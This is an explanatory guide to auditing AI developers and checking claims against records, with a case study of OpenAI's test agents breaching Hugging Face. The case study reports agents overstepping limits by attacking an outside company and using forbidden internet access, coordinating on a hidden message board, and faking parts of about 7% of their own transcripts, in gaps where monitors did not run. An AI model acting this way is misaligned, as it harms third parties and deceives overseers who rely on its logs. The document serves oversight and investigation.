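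The proposal also recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings expire when those conditions change. An auditor might write, for example, that a conclusion applies only until OpenAI next changes its monitoring system. To keep auditors honest, the proposal recommends disclosure of their financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A separate body would check the auditors' work. Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the many authors, and their organisations would gain work if developers adopted the plan.

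*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models are aligned. Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work. If they ask for more, the developer should provide it or explain why not. Assessors should work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter that states whether any redactions matter to its conclusions. A named senior employee should be responsible for the company's response, and serious problems that remain unresolved should go to the board.

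OpenAI's agreements fall well short of this. Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months, so each will see only one period of the company's work. A company that knows the dates can also postpone awkward decisions until the assessors have left. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions unannounced assessments as an option, and inspectors in some other industries already work on site. But those inspectors usually have legal authority, while METR and Apollo are there by the company's invitation.

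### Who chooses the assessor, and who pays

The best evidence on this question comes from Gujarat, in western India, where certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if that changed.

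A two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new auditing system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

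Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. In every 100 plants, then, auditors missed at least

59 − 7 = 52

that were breaking the limit. Many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

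The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat visits. A plant's emissions are either above or below the limit, but assessors can honestly disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. That probably makes bias easier to hide in AI assessments, because nobody can return the next day and prove the assessor wrong. On the other hand, METR's reputation among researchers depends on its honesty, while few people outside Gujarat had ever heard of the auditors there.

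Accenture's position at Anthropic resembles the old system in many ways. Anthropic chose Accenture and, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, will pay it directly. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, so Accenture earns money by helping other firms adopt the product it is now assessing.

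Accenture's business with its clients may be a bigger problem than the assessment fee. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That is about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the assessment work, but a finding that made its clients nervous about Claude could cost it much more. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the precedent of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

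On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on embedded evaluators. By mid-October it had over 200 signatures. It asks that evaluators, at a minimum:

- are not owned or governed by frontier AI companies;
- have no other significant commercial business with them;
- accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

Accenture meets the condition on ownership, and nothing suggests that its pay depends on what it finds, but it seems to fail the condition on other business. Even an assessor that met all three conditions could be in the position of the Gujarat auditors. They had a reason to report good news without a contract rewarding it, because they knew that a plant could hire someone else the following year. The letter's minimum would allow a developer to choose its assessor, pay it directly and replace it after a critical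 report.

Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It says it is paying Accenture because the work is urgent, but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, much as it did in the experiment. The partnership isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once. That would help if the evaluators examined the same things and could disagree in public.

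METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The companies still decide whether to give it access, and METR has admitted that this influences its judgement in small ways. However, METR (2026) published a review in May finding that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than anyone else. This is better evidence than a company's promise, but one case doesn't prove that assessors can criticise a company without losing access.

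The repeat visit would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Suppose an assessor reports on 40 tests and has described eight of them too favourably. If a second group reruns four of the 40 at random, the chance of including at least one of the eight is about 61%. If it reruns ten, the chance is about 92%. The developer would have to give the second group access, and neither the developer nor the original assessor should know beforehand which tests the group will repeat.

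## Checking what people said against the records

By this stage an investigator may have a tester's account, a company's survey answer, an assessor's report and a few logs, and they will probably conflict somewhere. Comparing them is mostly clerical work, but the order of the steps matters because someone who has already seen the records can easily interpret a claim to fit them.

### From a claim to a grade

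Before opening any records, the investigator should write down the exact wording of every claim and how big a difference from the records would make it wrong, and date the sheet. Suppose a tester said that her team planned two weeks of jailbreak tests, and the written plan allows nine working days. If the investigator hasn't set a limit beforehand, whether they accept nine days as "about two weeks" is likely to depend on whether they like her. Opinions, such as that a test was "enough", should go on a separate list.

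The next step is to match each claim to a record. Ideally, the person doing the matching doesn't know who made the claim. Differences in names and time zones cause many false mismatches. A model may have a code name in the tester's account, a version number in the logs and a public name in the system card. Logs often use Coordinated Universal Time, so a test that began on Tuesday evening in California appears under Wednesday.

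The investigator asks who made each record, when and why. An automatic access log is good evidence of when someone opened a model, but not of what they did with it. A calendar entry shows that people planned a meeting, which they may have cancelled. Timesheets show the hours a contractor billed, which may differ from the hours worked. An email written on the day of an incident is usually more reliable than a memo written the following week, when its author may already be worried about legal consequences.

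Even automatic records can be wrong if the system they record can interfere with them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with Redwood Research after the attack on Hugging Face, estimates that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. Those parts show one command where the agent had run another. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

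Who selected the records also matters. OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss agents that had talked to the attackers without taking part. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the agents' main message board.

After that, the investigator traces each account to its origin and grades the claim. This scale is one way to do it:

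| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Established | A record from the time, or an admission against the speaker's interest, and agreement from a source with a different origin |
| Well supported | One such record or admission, or two sources with different origins |
| Reported | A single origin, and no record that an outsider has seen |
| Disputed | Evidence of similar strength on both sides |
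| Refuted | A record that could hardly exist if the claim were true |

Intelligence services often use the Admiralty code, which grades how reliable a source usually is from A to F and how credible a particular piece of information is from 1 to 6. It is sensible to keep the two grades separate because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true. A spokesperson who has misled reporters before may still be right about a date, for example. If two people grade the claims independently, their disagreements show which grades depend on personal judgment.

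Finally, the investigator sends the company the claims and the reasons for each grade, leaving out anything that would identify a source, and asks for documents by a deadline. A reply can change a grade if it includes a record or admits something specific. If the company offers only a general assurance, the investigator reports it beside the claim without changing its grade. The write-up should also distinguish denials from replies that don't address the claim.

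### When a missing record counts

Suppose someone says that a test took place and nobody can find a record of it. The gap is evidence against the test only if somebody would have made a record, the company would have kept it, and the search would have found it. Let r be the probability of all three if the test took place, and q the probability that it took place, judged before the search. As with a refused attestation,

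probability that the test took place, given no record = q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + 1 − q).

If q is 50% and r is 0.9, the missing record lowers the probability to about 9%. If r is only 0.3, the probability falls only to about 41%.

An investigator can estimate how often a company's tests leave a report by checking for reports of tests that certainly took place. If nine out of ten of those tests left a report in the same folder, a missing report suggests that the claimed test may not have happened. If only three did, the company keeps poor records and a missing report means little. The comparison should use tests of similar size to the claimed one, since staff are more likely to write up a month of work than an afternoon's.

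It helps to ask for the company's deletion policy before asking for the records. If the company deletes all chats after 30 days, a lack of chats from March is not evidence of what happened that month. Deleting records after a request arrives is much more suspicious, but even then the reason matters. US federal courts can let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from the other side.

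### Two sources or one

Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the release team did or didn't know about a failed test. Two employees then say that it knew. Each would be four times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. If they learned it separately, the investigator can multiply the odds:

1 × 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 16/17 ≈ 94%.

But if both are repeating what a manager said at one meeting, the second employee adds nothing:

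1 × 4 = 4, or a probability of 4/5 = 80%.

The chance that the claim is false is then 20% instead of 6%. Sources often overlap only partly. If the second employee was at the meeting but also saw an email about the failed test, the chance is somewhere between 6% and 20%.

The factor of four is also an assumption. If an employee would accuse the release team whatever had happened, the factor should be one, meaning the accusation doesn't change the odds. And two people who have never met can make the same mistake, for instance if both assume the team followed its usual routine.

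To find out whether two people's accounts come from the same source, the investigator can ask each of them who told them, when, and who else was there. If both give the same wrong date or misspell a code name the same way, they probably got it from the same source.

Several news reports can also come from a single source. DT Next and other newspapers in India and Singapore carried the New York Times article about OpenAI's security, so a search finds several copies of one investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises a report by OpenAI, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

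### Correcting the total from a questionnaire

Suppose 80% of the people who return a questionnaire say they took part in a jailbreak test of a model before its release. The company gives the investigator access logs for one office, which are enough to check 60 of the answers. These 60 form the validation subsample, the reports an investigator checks against records to estimate the error rate of the rest.

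According to the logs, 40 of the 60 took part, and 38 of those said "yes", so the sensitivity (the share of participants who answer "yes") is 38/40 = 0.95. The other 20 did not take part, but only 12 of them said "no", so the specificity (the share of non-participants who answer "no") is 12/20 = 0.60.

If π is the true share of participants among everyone who replied, then

share who say "yes" = π × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity).

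Solving for π gives the correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π̂ = (share who say "yes" + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here it gives (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. This is the same calculation as for randomised response, except that the errors come from people's mistakes instead of the roll of a die.

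With a specificity of 0.40, the estimate falls to 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. Specificity could be that low, because the investigator has measured it on only 20 people. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78, which gives a corrected share between 56% and 79%, and error in the other figures would widen that range. Checking more people who did not take part would do the most to narrow it.

The correction assumes that the logs are right. If a tester borrowed a colleague's account, the logs won't show that she took part, and her truthful "yes" counts as an error. The correction also assumes that people in other offices make mistakes at the same rates. They may not, especially if staff in the checked office answered more carefully because they knew about the logs.

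If only 30% of people had said "yes", a specificity of 0.60 would give an impossible estimate of −18%, which means that the error rates from one office don't apply to the others. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the answers contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

Even a good correction applies only to the total. In the first case about 86% of the "yes" answers would be true, but the investigator wouldn't know which ones.

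### Estimating how many tests are missing

Interviews and records can each miss tests, and some tests may appear in neither. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish, gives a rough estimate of how many tests both missed. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half of the next catch has marks, they conclude that they marked about half the fish in the lake.

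Suppose staff name 18 rounds of testing in interviews, the company's records list 12, and nine rounds appear in both. Together, the investigator has seen

18 + 12 − 9 = 21 rounds.

The records contain nine of the 18 rounds that staff named, or half. If they also contain half of all the rounds that took place, the total is

18 × 12 / 9 = 24,

which suggests that three rounds are missing from both lists. With numbers this small, a 95% range runs from the 21 already seen to about 29.

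The estimate can fail in several ways:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other | The interviewer reads out the records, and staff "remember" two more rounds from them | 20 × 12 / 11 ≈ 22, too low |
| Every round is equally likely to be on a list | Big tests are both memorable and well documented, while small ones are neither | Too low |
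| Every round on the lists is real and about the right model | Three of the rounds that only staff named were tests of an earlier model | The estimate should have been 15 × 12 / 9 = 20 |
| The investigator matches rounds correctly | Two rounds have different names in the interviews and the records | The estimate should have been 18 × 12 / 11 ≈ 20 |
| Both lists cover the same period | Interviews cover May and June, and records cover April and May | Too high |

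Staff may also mention mainly the tests they know nobody wrote up, which reduces the overlap between the two lists and makes the estimate too high. A test that the company deliberately left out of its records, and that staff are afraid to mention, is almost certain to be missing from both lists. It is safest to publish 21 as a minimum and treat the other three as a reason to keep looking.

METR and Redwood used a related check on the agents' transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from their copy of the message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so it estimated that it could see a bit over 90% of the activity. An auditor could check testing records the same way, by picking 20 invoices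 from testing contractors and looking for the matching reports.

### Published trials and the regulator's files

Medicine has a good model for checking what companies publish against a fuller record that someone else holds. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles about 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

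A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to tell the FDA about its trials and how it plans to judge them, and then submit the results. The FDA's reviewers do their own analysis. Turner and colleagues took their list of trials from these reviews, so they knew about every registered trial before they searched the medical literature for publications. They then asked the drug companies about trials they couldn't find.

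There were 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 positive, and the companies or their researchers published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and three appeared as negative. Someone who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 94% of them apparently positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all 74 trials positive.

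The published articles made the drugs look about 32% more effective than the FDA's data did, with individual drugs ranging from 11% to 69%. Every drug still did better than a placebo in the FDA's data, so the articles were exaggerating real effects, which is harder to notice than making them up.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had never submitted the 22 missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also relied on the FDA's judgement of what counted as positive, although the FDA applied it to outcomes that the companies had chosen in advance.

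The method depends on having a complete list from someone other than the publisher. AI testing has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so an outsider who starts from system cards can't count the tests they leave out. An assessor inside a company could come closer by comparing the system card with the internal list of every evaluation run on the model. She could then sort the evaluations into those the company reported accurately, reported in a more flattering form, or left out. If she also had the plans written before the tests, she could see whether the company had changed its measure of success.

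### How closely OpenAI supervised its test runs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests of their hacking ability. Staff, the company and outside investigators have since described how closely OpenAI was supervising such tests, so the case is a good one for trying out the procedure.

The New York Times saw the emails in which the two employees warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring. The employees wrote them months before the attack, so hindsight can't have shaped them, which makes them much better evidence than a later memory of having been worried. But DT Next's version of the article doesn't date the emails or name the models, so readers can't tell whether the warnings were about the tests that later went wrong.

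The article also reports that executives told the two employees the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. It's unclear whether the reporters read that answer or only heard about it. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes only from the workers, who may not have known about every change. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and needs to move faster. The article doesn't quote him denying any of these claims. It discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

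OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on the tests involved in the incident. It had already been using them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work.

This is an admission against OpenAI's interest, and it has some outside support. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures said that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. The Decoder adds that models under evaluation run on a separate system that OpenAI doesn't monitor by default. Some of the four may also be the Times' sources, but they describe how OpenAI normally works, which they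 could know without having read OpenAI's report.

OpenAI's earlier account was more flattering. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), published on 18 August, quotes the company as saying that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only the "highest risk workloads". That is hard to reconcile with the later admission, since hacking tests on a very capable model with some safeguards switched off sound like high-risk work. Perhaps OpenAI had rated the tests lower because it trusted the isolation around them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published eight days after the article, says instead that the company's monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research.

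Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close tabs on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". He may well be right, but he was judging what OpenAI should have done, and his company was the victim.

OpenAI did have some monitoring in place. Its technical report describes security alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. After the first, responders traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the second, OpenAI took the affected service offline, made some changes and resumed the tests on 7 July. It stopped the hacking tests and began disabling them throughout its systems only after the third. The June alert reflects badly on OpenAI, so the company had little reason to invent it.

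An internal team had also noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet use in late May. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the agents' communication in early July. So at least part of the problem was how people handled the warnings they had.

On 26 August OpenAI published two versions of its main concession. According to the blog post, some early signals "should have triggered" an earlier response, but according to the technical report they "could have triggered" one. OpenAI admits a mistake only in the blog post, so it is worth quoting both versions and asking which one the company stands by.

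OpenAI's behaviour after the attack also suggests that it hadn't been following the tests closely. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It is unlikely to have done that if it had known its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face should have the message and could confirm what OpenAI asked.

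The independent investigation mostly covered what the agents did and why, so it doesn't settle the rest. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, which didn't include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the claims in OpenAI's own report were accurate. The investigators didn't see that report before it was published, and OpenAI could redact the investigators' report.

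The investigation was also limited by the dates it covered, which are worth checking in the original document. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, but according to METR, the agreed period began on 26 June, which includes the first alert. Virtually all the transcripts the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later, so they could say little about how staff handled the June alert. The warnings in May and the alert on 19 July fell outside the agreed period.

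METR had wanted a more extensive investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its proposal for outside researchers to find out which safeguards were active, run every model involved and search the training data. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR couldn't run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing that model.

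The investigators add an estimate that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. That volume makes OpenAI's admission about its monitors easier to believe, because working monitors would have had a lot to detect. The transcripts can't show whether anyone at OpenAI was reading them at the time.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it says it used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors for the retrospective reviews, and it doesn't make clear whether the current system includes those improvements. A fairer test would run the monitors as they were in early July on these transcripts mixed with ordinary ones, and also count false alarms.

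| Claim | Grade | Record that could change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees warned executives by email about the monitoring of tests | Well supported | The emails, with their dates and the models they mention |
| Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly | Reported | The executives' replies |
| OpenAI added no security measures in response | Reported | A log of security changes in the following weeks |
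| Chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the tests in the incident | Established | The settings of the evaluation system in July |
| OpenAI closely monitored its highest-risk work | Disputed | A list from June showing how OpenAI rated each kind of work |
| Nobody was monitoring the tests in any way | Refuted | Alert logs that don't match OpenAI's dates |
| Staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue | Well supported | The ticket for the alert on 27 June |
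| Today's monitors would have raised the alarm a day before the breach | Reported | A rerun by outsiders, using the monitors from early July |

People who worked on OpenAI's own inquiry could say where these records are. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of the three people OpenAI dismissed, the researchers Korbak and Balesni, had worked on it. Both men have a grievance, so their accounts are most useful as leads to documents. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike validate the inquiry's key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so OpenAI might claim that CrowdStrike's work is privileged.

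The last step is to send OpenAI the table and ask what the on-call staff knew on 27 June when they advised against stopping the run, who approved the restart on 7 July, and whether that person had heard about the message board. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the early signs. In its first statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, so the committee's papers may already contain the answers.
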